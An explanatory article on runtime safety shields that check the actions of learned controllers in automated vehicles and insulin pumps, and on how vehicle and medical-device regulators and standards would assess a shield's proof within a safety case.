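# Certifying runtime shields for urban automated driving and intelligent medical devices

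## What a shield does and what its certification has to establish

A runtime shield is a component that sits between an automated controller, called the base controller, and the vehicle or patient the controller acts on. It checks each action the controller proposes before the action takes effect, and blocks or replaces any that would break a stated safety rule. Shielding is one form of runtime enforcement, which covers every technique that alters a running system's behaviour so that it keeps to a specification, a precise statement of the rules. The base controller is often a neural network that learned its behaviour from data or by trial and error, and nobody can work out in advance everything such a network will do. The main attraction of a shield is that a developer can analyse a small checking component far more thoroughly than it can such a network.

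A robotaxi approaches a pedestrian crossing at 40 km/h. Its base controller proposes an acceleration or a braking force many times a second, and the car must not enter the crossing while someone is on it. If the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s² after a half-second delay, it needs about 18 metres to stop, so a check at the painted line would come too late. The shield has to overrule a controller that is still not braking 18 metres before the line.

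An automatic insulin pump poses the same problem over a longer timescale. Every few minutes, its controller reads a glucose sensor under the skin and proposes a dose. The rule might be that no dose may take the patient's glucose below 70 mg/dL. Insulin acts for hours, and the pump can't remove it once delivered. Suppose that the sensor reads 180 mg/dL, that one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL, and that one unit from an earlier dose has yet to act. If the controller proposes two more units, the forecast is 180 − 3 × 40 = 60 mg/dL, which breaks the rule. The shield would cut the dose to 1.75 units, for a forecast of exactly 70 mg/dL. Real glucose models must also account for meals, exercise and delay, but the principle is the same. This is a predictive shield, which forecasts the result of each candidate action and rejects those forecast to break a rule.

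Both checks need a state estimate, which is what the sensors and their software report about the world and may differ from the true state. They also need an environment model, which describes how the road or the body can respond. A developer uses the model and the rules to compute the safe set, the states from which the shield can always find an action that follows the rules, whichever of the modeled responses occurs. The shield must keep the system inside that set.

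### Two ways of connecting a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes shields placed before the base controller and shields placed after it. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the controller a list of safe actions and the controller picks one. At 18 metres from an occupied crossing, the robotaxi's list would contain only hard braking. In post-shielding, the controller proposes any action, and the shield either lets it through or substitutes a safe one, as in the pump's cut from 2 units to 1.75. Each action the shield changes or blocks counts as an intervention. In both arrangements, Alshiekh and colleagues want minimum interference, meaning that the shield forbids an action only if it could endanger safety.

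Developers usually choose between a pre-shield and a post-shield for engineering convenience. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that several learning algorithms already accept a list of forbidden actions, so a pre-shield is simple to add to them but awkward to add to others. A post-shield fits almost any controller because it overwrites the output. The choice also matters to an assessor, because behind a pre-shield the learned controller still issues the final command. The guarantee therefore holds only if the controller's software cannot issue a forbidden action, and the developer has to show this. A post-shield is itself the last component before the brakes or the pump motor, and the developer has analysed it.

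A post-shield also has to choose its replacement well. Any dose from zero to 1.75 units would satisfy the pump's rule, but a dose of zero would needlessly leave the patient's glucose high. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in an engine controller, where the rule allowed any value of an error signal between −0.2 and 0.2, including values that would make the signal jump about in a way no real engine should. The paper adds a second criterion that favours smooth corrections and tests the shields on seven applications, including autonomous driving and blood glucose control.

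### Where the idea comes from

The earliest work behind shields comes from computer security. According to *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), a monitor that can only watch a program's steps and stop the program when the next step would break the policy can enforce only safety properties. Every violation of a safety property shows up after a finite number of steps. "The program never sends a message after reading a file" is a safety property, but "a customer who has paid eventually gets the service" is not, because the monitor can never conclude that the service will not come. Similarly, a monitor might enforce "never enter an occupied crossing" but cannot enforce "reach the passenger's destination eventually".

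Schneider saw no impediment to using such monitors in safety-critical systems, as long as the monitor has enough control over its target to stop it. A monitor cannot stop time, so a halting monitor cannot enforce a rule that no user may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource, even though that rule is a safety property. Cars present the same problem, because halting a robotaxi's software does not stop the vehicle. Later researchers developed monitors that do more than stop a program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* describes edit automata, monitors that can insert actions on a program's behalf and suppress dangerous ones.

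Control engineers developed a similar design. The computer scientist Lui Sha's Simplex architecture pairs a simple, verified controller with a complex one that nobody can fully verify. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting example, in which the system runs a fast, unverified program, checks that its output is in order, and uses a slow, verified program if the check fails or time runs out. A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right command. Simplex therefore checks only whether the system would still be within its margin of stability after the command. It rejects commands that might lead to instability and accepts all others. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation for a committee that Sha chaired, described the result as having the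 safety of one algorithm and the features of another.

Sha's examples already include vehicles and medicine. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can stabilise. His medical example is a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. The patient is the component that nobody can verify, so the pump as a whole has to be safe however often she presses the button.

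Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues introduced shields under that name in *Shield Synthesis* (2015). They wanted an algorithm to generate the checking component directly from the rules. Their example is a set of traffic lights where a highway meets a farm road. The two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for an interval before green passes from one road to the other. The controller may be very complicated, with sensors for cars and buttons for pedestrians, but the shield only enforces those three rules. It cannot halt the lights or wait to see what comes next, so it corrects a wrong output in the same time step.

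Bloem and colleagues also concluded that, instead of certifying a complex design against its critical requirements, "we only need to certify this shield", or the procedure that generates it. This makes shields attractive to anyone who needs an approval. The conclusion is nearly right for the traffic lights, because all three rules are about the lamps, which the shield sets, and the only outside fact the shield needs is whether an emergency vehicle is coming. The conclusion is weaker when a rule is about the physical world. The robotaxi's rule is about where a car and a person are, and the shield doesn't set either position because it can only command the brakes.

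Alshiekh and colleagues dealt with part of this when they applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from rewards. They computed the shield from the rules and an abstraction of the environment. In their example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge, so the shield must rule out every state from which going over is unavoidable. Their guarantee holds largely regardless of how the learning algorithm works, but the abstraction has to be conservative, meaning that it allows for everything the real environment can do. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, surveyed the methods that followed and named partly unknown dynamics as one of the main difficulties, along with the need to decide immediately because a shield cannot pause the environment.

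### From a theorem to a safety case

A shield's developer proves, roughly, that if the system starts in the safe set and its environment stays within the environment model, no sequence of proposals from the base controller leads to a violation of the specification. Some shields have a weaker, probabilistic guarantee that the chance of a violation within a given number of steps stays below a threshold. Both guarantees are theorems about a mathematical object, but an authority has to decide whether a particular car or pump, with its worn brakes or ageing sensor, is safe enough for people to use.

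Suppose the road is wet and the robotaxi's brakes can slow it by only 3 metres per second every second instead of 5. The shield acts at 18 metres, as the developer proved it would, but the car still reaches the crossing at about 25 km/h. The proof is correct, but one of its assumptions has failed. An assumption is a condition on the world, the sensors or the hardware without which the shield's guarantee does not hold. The pump can fail in the same way. If its sensor reads 20 mg/dL too high, the permitted dose of 1.75 units lowers the patient's glucose to 50 mg/dL instead of 70.

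*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a shield can keep a system out of any state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly, or protect against a dangerous state that the model wrongly marks as harmless. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies related methods to the commitments of AI agents, and its enforcement likewise depends on the proof and on assumptions about execution.

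A safety case usually connects the theorem to the product. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In the United Nations' draft driving rules, it consists of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), contrasts this approach with a single performance figure that every vehicle would have to reach. A safety case for an insulin pump can take the same form, with a patient's daily life as the stated use instead of driving.

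### The seven claims

The claim that a shielded system is acceptably safe breaks down into seven smaller claims. All seven must hold, and they require different kinds of evidence.

| | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rules are the right ones | Hazard analysis; review by traffic or clinical experts |
| 2 | The environment model covers what really happens | Measurements from roads or patients, set against the model's limits |
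| 3 | The shield's proof and its implementation are correct | Mathematical proof; verification of code, timing and isolation |
| 4 | The state estimate is good enough | Measured sensor and perception errors in the conditions of use |
| 5 | The fallback is safe | Analysis and tests, including tests with failed parts |
| 6 | Interventions do not cause greater harm | Counts and outcomes of interventions in simulation, trials and use |
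| 7 | All this stays true in service | Monitoring, incident reports and control of changes |

A shield can correctly enforce the wrong rules. Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file works only if the developer has found every way the program can send a message, and some of these may be deep in the code. The developer of a driving shield must be just as careful in deciding whether "someone is on the crossing" includes a child who is about to step off the kerb. The pump's rule has a more obvious gap, because it forbids only glucose values below 70 mg/dL and so allows a patient to stay at 300 mg/dL all day.

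The wet road falls under the claim about the environment model, and the misreading sensor falls under the claim about the state estimate. Developers can narrow both claims by limiting the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. If a robotaxi stays off wet roads, its developers need no evidence about wet braking, but the vehicle needs a reliable way to detect rain.

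A system's fallback is what it does when no normal action is acceptable, because a part has broken or the system has left the safe set. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a predefined action such as braking or landing, or else the safest action still available. Stopping is often reasonable for a car, but less so on a level crossing. Stopping an insulin pump protects the patient from low glucose for a while, but after some hours it puts many patients at risk of dangerously high glucose.

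Interventions have drawbacks even when each one follows the rules. Schneider noted that a policy stricter than necessary still prevents every violation, and that the extreme case is a policy that permits nothing. For a robotaxi, that would mean never leaving the depot. A less extreme shield that brakes hard for every shadow makes rear-end collisions more likely, and one that reduces every insulin dose may lower the patient's time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a mild example from a simulated delivery drone. With a shield that tolerated no risk, the drone took the longest route and earned a lower reward than with shields that tolerated a little risk.

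Any of these answers can change after approval, because brake pads wear, software updates change the base controller and sometimes the shield, and a patient's need for insulin drifts over months. The seventh claim is therefore about keeping the approval evidence current while the system is in service.

The proof mainly supports the third claim, that the shield itself is correct, but is not enough on its own to establish even that claim. According to Sha, a Simplex design must also prevent faults in the complex software from corrupting the simple part, and the simple part must run on time and keep working through the faults the designers planned for. A theorem about an algorithm covers none of these requirements unless the developer has extended it to the code and the hardware.

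Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the seven claims and treats them as independent, which is unrealistic. Her confidence that all seven hold is then 0.95 to the seventh power, or about 70%. If a flawless proof and implementation make the third claim certain, that figure rises to about 74%.

A proof is still worth more than those four points, because the developer has to write down its assumptions. A test engineer can then check them. For example, the engineer can test on a wet road whether "the brakes slow the car by at least 5 metres per second every second, after a delay of no more than half a second".

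## What approval authorities ask of automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted two texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of a separate 1998 agreement, including the United States. The two texts set nearly the same requirements. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among their supporters.

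Neither text contains a test that a shield could simply pass. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rule-making. A developer who has proved a shield correct must therefore still persuade an assessor that the proof applies to the vehicle.

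Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In its formal notice, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 agreement six months from 30 July 2026 to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the Regulation takes effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. UN News instead expected it to take effect roughly a month after the vote. Under the 1998 agreement, the vote establishes a global regulation, but it binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into national law. A country that decides it cannot do so has to tell the forum why, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

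### The required level of safety

An automated driving system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and must drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The January 2026 draft also requires that the system's driving not cause collisions, that it follow traffic rules, and that it detect and respond to whatever matters for the driving task. If it cannot avoid a collision, it must aim to make the collision less severe. Sidley notes that the draft gives no numbers for any of these requirements. Before the June vote, the drafters mostly corrected numbering and removed brackets in Regulation No. 185, but they also changed provisions on fallback and data recording. Developers should therefore use the final text for those two subjects.

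The clause on collisions allows no exceptions. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, told NHTSA that nobody can meet it, because sensors get obscured, other road users behave unpredictably and physics limits how quickly vehicles can stop. A shield's proof relies on assumptions about the same three things. The Alliance wanted the clause rewritten in terms of unreasonable risk. An assessor would then need to know how often those assumptions fail, which the proof does not establish.

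Industry and consumer groups agree that there is no measure for comparing an automated system with a human driver. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, asked NHTSA to clarify how anyone would show equivalence. A proposed amendment to the draft guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers choose or combine approaches. No approach would be presumed better, and each manufacturer would be expected to explain its choice. A shield's proof contributes little to the comparison. It can show that the robotaxi brakes 18 metres before an occupied crossing, but a careful driver might have slowed much earlier, after seeing a ball roll out between parked cars.

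### What the manufacturer has to produce

The safety case contains a description of the system, a safety concept, and an argument that links claims to evidence. It must state the operational design domain, including geographic limits, lighting and the other road users the system will meet, and address "reasonably foreseeable" situations. The Alliance complains that the draft doesn't specify how many scenarios are enough, which leaves manufacturers with "an infinite test space". A proof helps because it covers every combination of speed and distance in the environment model, whereas a test covers only one. It doesn't cover hazards missing from the model, such as a mattress falling off a lorry if the model has no falling objects.

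The manufacturer's safety management system supports the safety case. It comprises the processes for finding and controlling risk from development until the vehicle leaves service, and authorities audit it. The draft extends the system to suppliers, so a company that sells a shield to a carmaker should expect questions about how the two firms pass safety requirements to each other. The Alliance notes that the draft does not specify how often audits happen or what qualifications auditors need.

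Manufacturers must validate the system by simulation, on test tracks and on real roads. *UN automated driving regulation*, by the British law firm Shoosmiths, stresses that no single method is sufficient. A manufacturer that relies on simulation must show that its tools are credible and that it understands their limits, and the draft regulation also calls for records of individual staff members' qualifications. These rules matter for a shield because its developer will probably use simulation to find out how often it intervenes and what happens next. The shield's environment model also represents the real road, so it needs the same kind of scrutiny as a simulator, and an assessor could reasonably ask the same questions about it.

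After reviewing the manufacturer's evidence, an authority may run its own confirmatory tests. The draft leaves these tests to each country and does not define the scenarios precisely. A developer should expect an assessor to test a shield's assumptions directly, for example by asking for an emergency stop on wet cobbles.

The rules call the fallback state a mitigated risk condition, which usually means a stopped vehicle. A British working paper on the documents page of GlobalAutoRegs lists the reasons a vehicle might need one, including faults, collisions, leaving the operational design domain and a human user who fails to take over. A proof that the robotaxi can always stop does not establish that it will stop somewhere safe. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE International, an engineering standards body, argued for guidance under which every system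 aims to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules after leaving its domain.

Under the draft, manufacturers must notify authorities promptly of critical occurrences, report significant ones soon afterwards and send periodic reports on wider trends. Two of the reporting thresholds are an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow. A shield intervention that prevents a crash would meet neither. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records SAE's finding that the draft requires a report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not when it reaches one in an unsafe place. Manufacturers might therefore not have to report a robotaxi whose shield stops it on tram tracks. Developers who want to know whether their shields do harm will have to collect more data than the rules require.

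The details are still changing. The drafters have written a guidance document to help manufacturers and authorities apply both texts consistently. It went to the World Forum for its November 2026 session, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date. The United Kingdom has listed places where Regulation No. 185 has a requirement without a matching assessment, or an assessment without a matching requirement. A safety case written today therefore needs to cover both the requirements and the assessments.

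Two other proposals from October 2026 are relevant to shields. The United Kingdom and its vehicle approval agency have considered approving an automated driving system separately from the vehicle. This would spare a supplier repeated assessments for different vehicles, but both warn that requirements are hard to split and that legal responsibility could become unclear. These problems would be worse for a shield, because it is only part of a driving system and its guarantee depends on another company's brakes. Japan has proposed reviewing the rules for end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. Its concerns include limited insight into how such a model decides and the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident. A shield gives investigators a clear record of which rule it applied, but if it takes its state estimate from the same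 model, it inherits that model's mistakes.

### Approval before sale and self-certification

Under type approval, an authority examines a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the procedures and technical specifications for approving fully automated vehicles, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. According to its preamble on EUR-Lex, these systems are too complex to assess through performance requirements and tests alone, so the manufacturer must also supply documents showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users. A shield's proof would belong among those documents, and the vehicle would still have to pass the tests.

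American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Federal safety standards must be objective enough for a company to determine whether its vehicle complies, and NHTSA acts mainly after sale, through enforcement and defect investigations. No federal standard yet covers the automated driving system itself. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its regulations, although the text may influence what American officials regard as credible evidence.

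Recent US activity has mostly removed obstacles to automated driving. On 3 June 2026 NHTSA published 14 final rules that deleted obsolete text from its regulations, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). A manufacturer whose design cannot meet an existing standard may apply for an exemption. According to a notice in the Federal Register, one statutory ground is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. On 31 July NHTSA opened a comment period, which runs until 31 July 2027, on new voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and verification. In Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace much of the current patchwork of state rules.

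An American developer may therefore put a shielded robotaxi on the road before any federal official has read its safety case. The first outsider to read it sceptically could be a defect investigator or a lawyer for someone the vehicle injured. The Alliance asked NHTSA to protect internal safety analyses from use as admissions in court. A shield's list of assumptions is such an analysis, and companies may be tempted to write down fewer of them, which would remove much of the proof's value.

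### What the industry standards require

Engineering standards cover much of what these rules leave open. ISO 26262 deals with harm from faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including their software. It grades hazards from A (lowest) to D (highest), according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether people could still control it. A failure to brake for pedestrians in a city would probably receive a high grade. The standard allows a developer to divide a grade D requirement between two sufficiently independent components. The shield can then be developed to grade D, while the base controller needs only ordinary quality management. This option is very attractive to developers when the controller is a neural network that nobody could develop to grade D.

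The division is allowed only if the developer shows that the two components are independent, much as Sha required for Simplex. It also applies only to hazards the shield guards against. If the shield's only rule concerns pedestrian crossings, it will not intervene when the controller brakes violently with an empty road ahead and a lorry close behind, so the controller must meet the full requirement for that hazard by itself.

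ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken. The robotaxi on the wet road is such a case, because its brakes and shield both work as designed. Under the standard, the developer looks for triggering conditions such as rain, glare or unusual clothing, and argues that the risk from unknown conditions is acceptably low. A proof handles the conditions inside the environment model well, but the developer needs data from real roads for everything outside it.

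ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles, and covers matters such as training data and the safety argument for a learned component. Most driving systems still need this assurance when they have a shield, because they use neural networks to detect pedestrians and the shield acts on the output of those networks. The proof allows the base controller to propose anything, but a developer who wants to put less effort into assuring a learned controller should expect to put much of the effort saved into assuring perception.

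IEEE 2846 identifies what a driving safety model must assume about other road users, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, but leaves the values to the developer. Those values make a large difference. The robotaxi needs about 2.7 seconds to stop from 40 km/h. In that time a pedestrian at 1.5 m/s covers about 4 metres, and one at 3 m/s covers about 8. If the model allows for running, the shield has to account for people on a much wider strip of pavement, and will probably brake for many who never step into the road.

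UL 4600 is a standard for the safety case as a whole. It gives developers long lists of hazards and mistakes to consider, requires independent assessment, and calls for measurements in service that would reveal a false claim. It sets no pass mark for driving performance. For a shield, a useful measurement would be how often the brakes deliver less than the 5 m/s² assumed in the proof.

### How far a proof meets the requirements

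| Requirement | What a proof can contribute | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do not cause collisions | No action by the base controller leads to a collision while the assumptions hold | How often the assumptions fail |
| Follow traffic rules | The system obeys every rule the developer has stated formally | Whether the formal rules match local law |
| Detect and respond to road users | The response is correct once the state estimate includes them | Whether the sensors detect them |
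| Match a careful human driver | Very little | Comparison with human driving |
| Reach a mitigated risk condition | A way to stop exists from every state in the safe set | Performance with failed parts; safety of the stopping place |
| Operate a safety management system | A list of assumptions to manage | Audits of staff, processes and suppliers |
| Monitor and report in service | A list of conditions to monitor | Data from vehicles in use |

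Of the texts discussed here, ISO 26262 most clearly gives credit for formal proof. Its part on software recommends formal verification as one method for checking designs and code at grades C and D. At the same grades, inspection and static code analysis, in which a tool examines a program without running it, have the stronger label "highly recommended". The credit is for proof that software matches its design and does not extend to a theorem about pedestrians and braking distances.

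The UN validation scheme uses simulation, track tests and road tests, but not formal proof. A manufacturer can still include a proof in the safety case, where the assessor decides how much weight to give it. Developers should not expect a proof to replace any of these tests, but it may let them focus the tests on the proof's assumptions, which is more useful than repeating situations the proof already covers.

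### The dispute over safety cases

This gives great weight to a document that the manufacturer writes about its own product. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that this invites confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

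Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) examined the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, in which all 14 people on board died after a fire. The aircraft had a safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that those responsible widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years. He also found that preparing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise that missed serious design flaws.

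Supporters of safety cases usually reply that independent assessment and fixed tests correct the bias. The Nimrod is evidence against this, because the project had an independent adviser, which approved work that Haddon-Cave thought it plainly should not have. The draft UN text requires an independent review but does not say whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants internal reviewers to qualify if they are sufficiently separate from the development team. Consumer Reports wants the agency or independent experts to check the claims, and warns that a safety case could otherwise become a "documentation exercise". Consumer Reports has the stronger argument given what happened with the Nimrod, but an outside reviewer also needs enough time and explicit instructions to look for faults.

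Some properties are still subject to fixed tests. GlobalAutoRegs records that the UN's vehicle experts approved removing a draft provision that would have let manufacturers demonstrate an automated vehicle's stability through its safety case. But the new rules contain few tests with a fixed pass mark for automated driving itself, which weakens that half of the reply.

A shield's proof is less exposed to this bias than most of a safety case, because an outsider can run a proof checker and get the same result however much the developer wants the product to succeed. But the bias can still affect the choice of assumptions. A team that measured a braking deceleration of 5 m/s² on a dry track has an incentive to use that figure in its model. The assessor should ask for the same measurement on the slipperiest road in the operational design domain, with the most worn brakes the maintenance rules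 allow.

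## What regulators ask of devices that dose or pace automatically

A maker of automatic insulin pumps has less freedom than a carmaker to choose its own assumptions. In the United States, the dosing software may take glucose readings only from a type of sensor that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has defined. It may control only a matching type of pump, unless the agency accepts an alternative. The manufacturer must also show how patients fare with the system. A proof that no dose will take glucose below 70 mg/dL is useful evidence, but it doesn't cover most of what the FDA asks for.

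### The American rules for insulin dosing software

FDA places medical devices in three classes, with the strictest requirements in class III. A new kind of device automatically goes into class III, whatever its risk, and needs premarket approval unless FDA reclassifies it. In July 2019, the pump company Tandem Diabetes Care asked FDA to classify its Control-IQ dosing software, and FDA put it in class II that December. The resulting regulation, 21 CFR 862.1356, appears in FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). It covers devices that calculate drug doses from glucose and other inputs and command a connected pump to deliver them.

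Later manufacturers can use a less burdensome route called 510(k), in which they show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A learned controller behind a shield could take this route only if FDA agreed that the new technology raised no different questions of safety or effectiveness. The first company to try should discuss this with FDA before it applies.

A dosing controller stays in class II only if it meets eight special controls. The first and longest covers testing and requires clinical data that represent the intended patients and uses, with separate data for each type of insulin or a reason for omitting them. It also requires a study showing that users can operate the device safely, a strategy for secure communication, and specifications for the sensor, the pump and any phone that runs the software. If a proof assumes a limit on sensor error, the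 sensor specification has to guarantee that limit. The manufacturer must also agree with the makers of the connected devices on who handles complaints and reports of harm.

The same control requires therapy to stay safe when a connection drops. The Omnipod 5, an automatic pump, delivers no more than the patient's preprogrammed background insulin after 20 minutes without sensor data, according to an online summary by the consultancy Innolitics.

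The second control requires the manufacturer to trace every hazard to a measure that controls it and to validate each measure in the final design. The manufacturer must also document how these measures affect the device's essential performance. For a shield, that means recording how much its insulin cuts raise patients' glucose, as well as how many low readings they prevent.

The third control covers the interfaces between devices. The devices must pair securely, transmit data reliably, and share information such as battery level and remaining insulin. The controller must keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified limits, so the shield needs a defined response to an impossible glucose reading. There must also be a safe way to update the software.

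The fourth control is a record of critical events, including commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. The required list does not include doses that a base controller proposed and a shield then reduced. A log that met only the minimum might show that the device delivered 1.75 units but not that the base controller had proposed 2. The developer should store both figures, because otherwise nobody can count how often the shield intervened.

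The fifth and sixth controls limit the device to approved types of sensor and pump. The sensor type has its own special controls, under FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022). The seventh control requires a training plan for patients and clinicians. The eighth requires labelling that names the compatible insulins and devices, warns against use in children unless there is evidence that the device is safe for them, and reports how often study participants had severe low glucose or other serious events.

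FDA has already cleared software that resembles a shield. FDA's *Product Classification* has a separate entry, under the same regulation, for controllers that suspend and resume insulin at set thresholds. On 3 February 2026 the agency cleared Medtronic's Predictive Low Glucose Technology, which FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) and its attached summary describe as a software-only device with no user interface of its own. A supplier that wants to sell a medical shield separately therefore has a precedent that a supplier of driving shields lacks. The precedent is limited because systems of this kind normally interrupt insulin that a patient or clinician has programmed, whereas a shield over a learned controller must handle any dose the controller proposes.

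### Why pacemakers take the harder route

Implanted pacemakers remain in class III, so a manufacturer needs premarket approval. FDA examines the safety and effectiveness of that particular device, and similarity to an earlier one is not enough. If the manufacturer later makes a change that affects safety or effectiveness, it generally has to apply for a supplement to the approval.

Many pacemakers adjust their rate automatically, for example by pacing faster when a motion sensor detects exercise. A shield could keep the pacing rate between 60 and 130 beats per minute whatever the algorithm proposed. Proving that it does so would be much simpler than for the pump, because the device sets the pacing rate directly, just as the traffic-light shield sets the lamps. The proof would not show that the heart responds to each pulse.

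A device can be hard to get approved even when the proof is easy. A patient with a faulty insulin pump can disconnect it and inject insulin by hand. A patient who depends on a pacemaker may faint within seconds if it stops pacing, and replacing it takes surgery.

### What FDA expects of closed-loop control

FDA has also written guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), for any device that automatically adjusts something in the body using feedback from a sensor, including ventilators and anaesthesia machines as well as insulin systems. The guidance is not binding, but it is a good indication of what reviewers will ask. Parts of it may apply to pacemakers, although FDA notes that implants raise further issues, such as long-term use, that the guidance does not cover.

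The guidance recommends features that amount to a simple shield. FDA suggests that manufacturers consider limits on how much a device delivers, how fast the delivery changes, and the total delivered over time, including any amount the body has not yet responded to. In the pump example, this last limit accounts for the unit of insulin from an earlier dose. FDA's own example is an anaesthesia machine that should never deliver gas with less than 21% oxygen.

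Mathematical analysis can support a submission, but FDA wants the manufacturer to explain how simplifying assumptions limit the analysis's ability to predict clinical performance. The manufacturer should also describe how safety mechanisms and fallback modes compensate for those limits. For example, a reviewer will want to know what protects the patient if she has been exercising and one unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 60 mg/dL instead of the assumed 40. In that case, the permitted 1.75 units and the earlier unit would together take her from 180 to 15 mg/dL, which could kill her.

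In the guidance, regulators ask manufacturers to establish how much the response varies between patients and within one patient over time, in both normal and worst-case conditions. A shield's developer needs the same ranges for the environment model. The proof can then cover the most sensitive patient in the range, but most other patients will get less insulin than they could safely take.

Closed-loop control can also hide a patient's decline. If a device keeps a reading stable by steadily changing the treatment, the reading never sets off an alarm, and nobody may notice that the patient is getting worse. A shield could similarly hide a failing base controller by reducing one bad dose after another. FDA recommends telling the user when a device is near its limits, for example when it has delivered at its maximum rate for longer than expected. A shielded pump should likewise alert someone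 when the shield starts intervening frequently.

FDA asks the manufacturer of a device with a learned controller to describe the model and its training, and to explain how the patients in the training and test data represent the intended users. It gives no specific recommendations on how to design the controller, and refers companies that need more guidance to its Q-Submission programme, where they can get feedback before applying. Manufacturers should provide this information about the model and data even when the device has a shield, because patients depend on the learned controller for good treatment whenever the shield does not intervene.

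### Authorising changes in advance

The manufacturer of a learned controller will probably want to retrain it as more data arrive. FDA can authorise such changes when it authorises the device, under a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new marketing submission (Fox, *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance*).

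FDA first issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024. The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, August 2025). It covers premarket approval as well as the class II routes (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*), so a pacemaker could have a plan too.

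A shield fits well with such a plan because the proof still holds after retraining, as long as the shield, its rules and its environment model stay the same. But a retrained controller might propose larger doses, trigger the shield five times as often and leave patients with less stable glucose. The plan should therefore cap how often the shield intervenes and set a minimum time in range, and the manufacturer should withhold any update that fails either limit in testing.

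Changes to the shield itself are harder to authorise in advance. Lowering its threshold from 70 to 65 mg/dL, for instance, changes the guarantee that justified authorising the retraining. It may be unclear which guidance applies, because a shield generated from written rules may contain no AI. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* notes that FDA published a separate draft in August 2024 that extends change control plans to devices without AI. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed that guidance for completion by 30 September 2026. A manufacturer that expects to revise its shield should ask FDA which document to follow.

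FDA's broader guidance on AI in devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft. It proposes what a marketing submission should contain and how manufacturers should manage AI software throughout its life. FDA invited comments until 7 April 2025 and marked the draft as not for implementation. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the agency named the final version among its top priorities for the next 12 months. Developers can use the draft to anticipate questions, but they should not base a safety case on its details.

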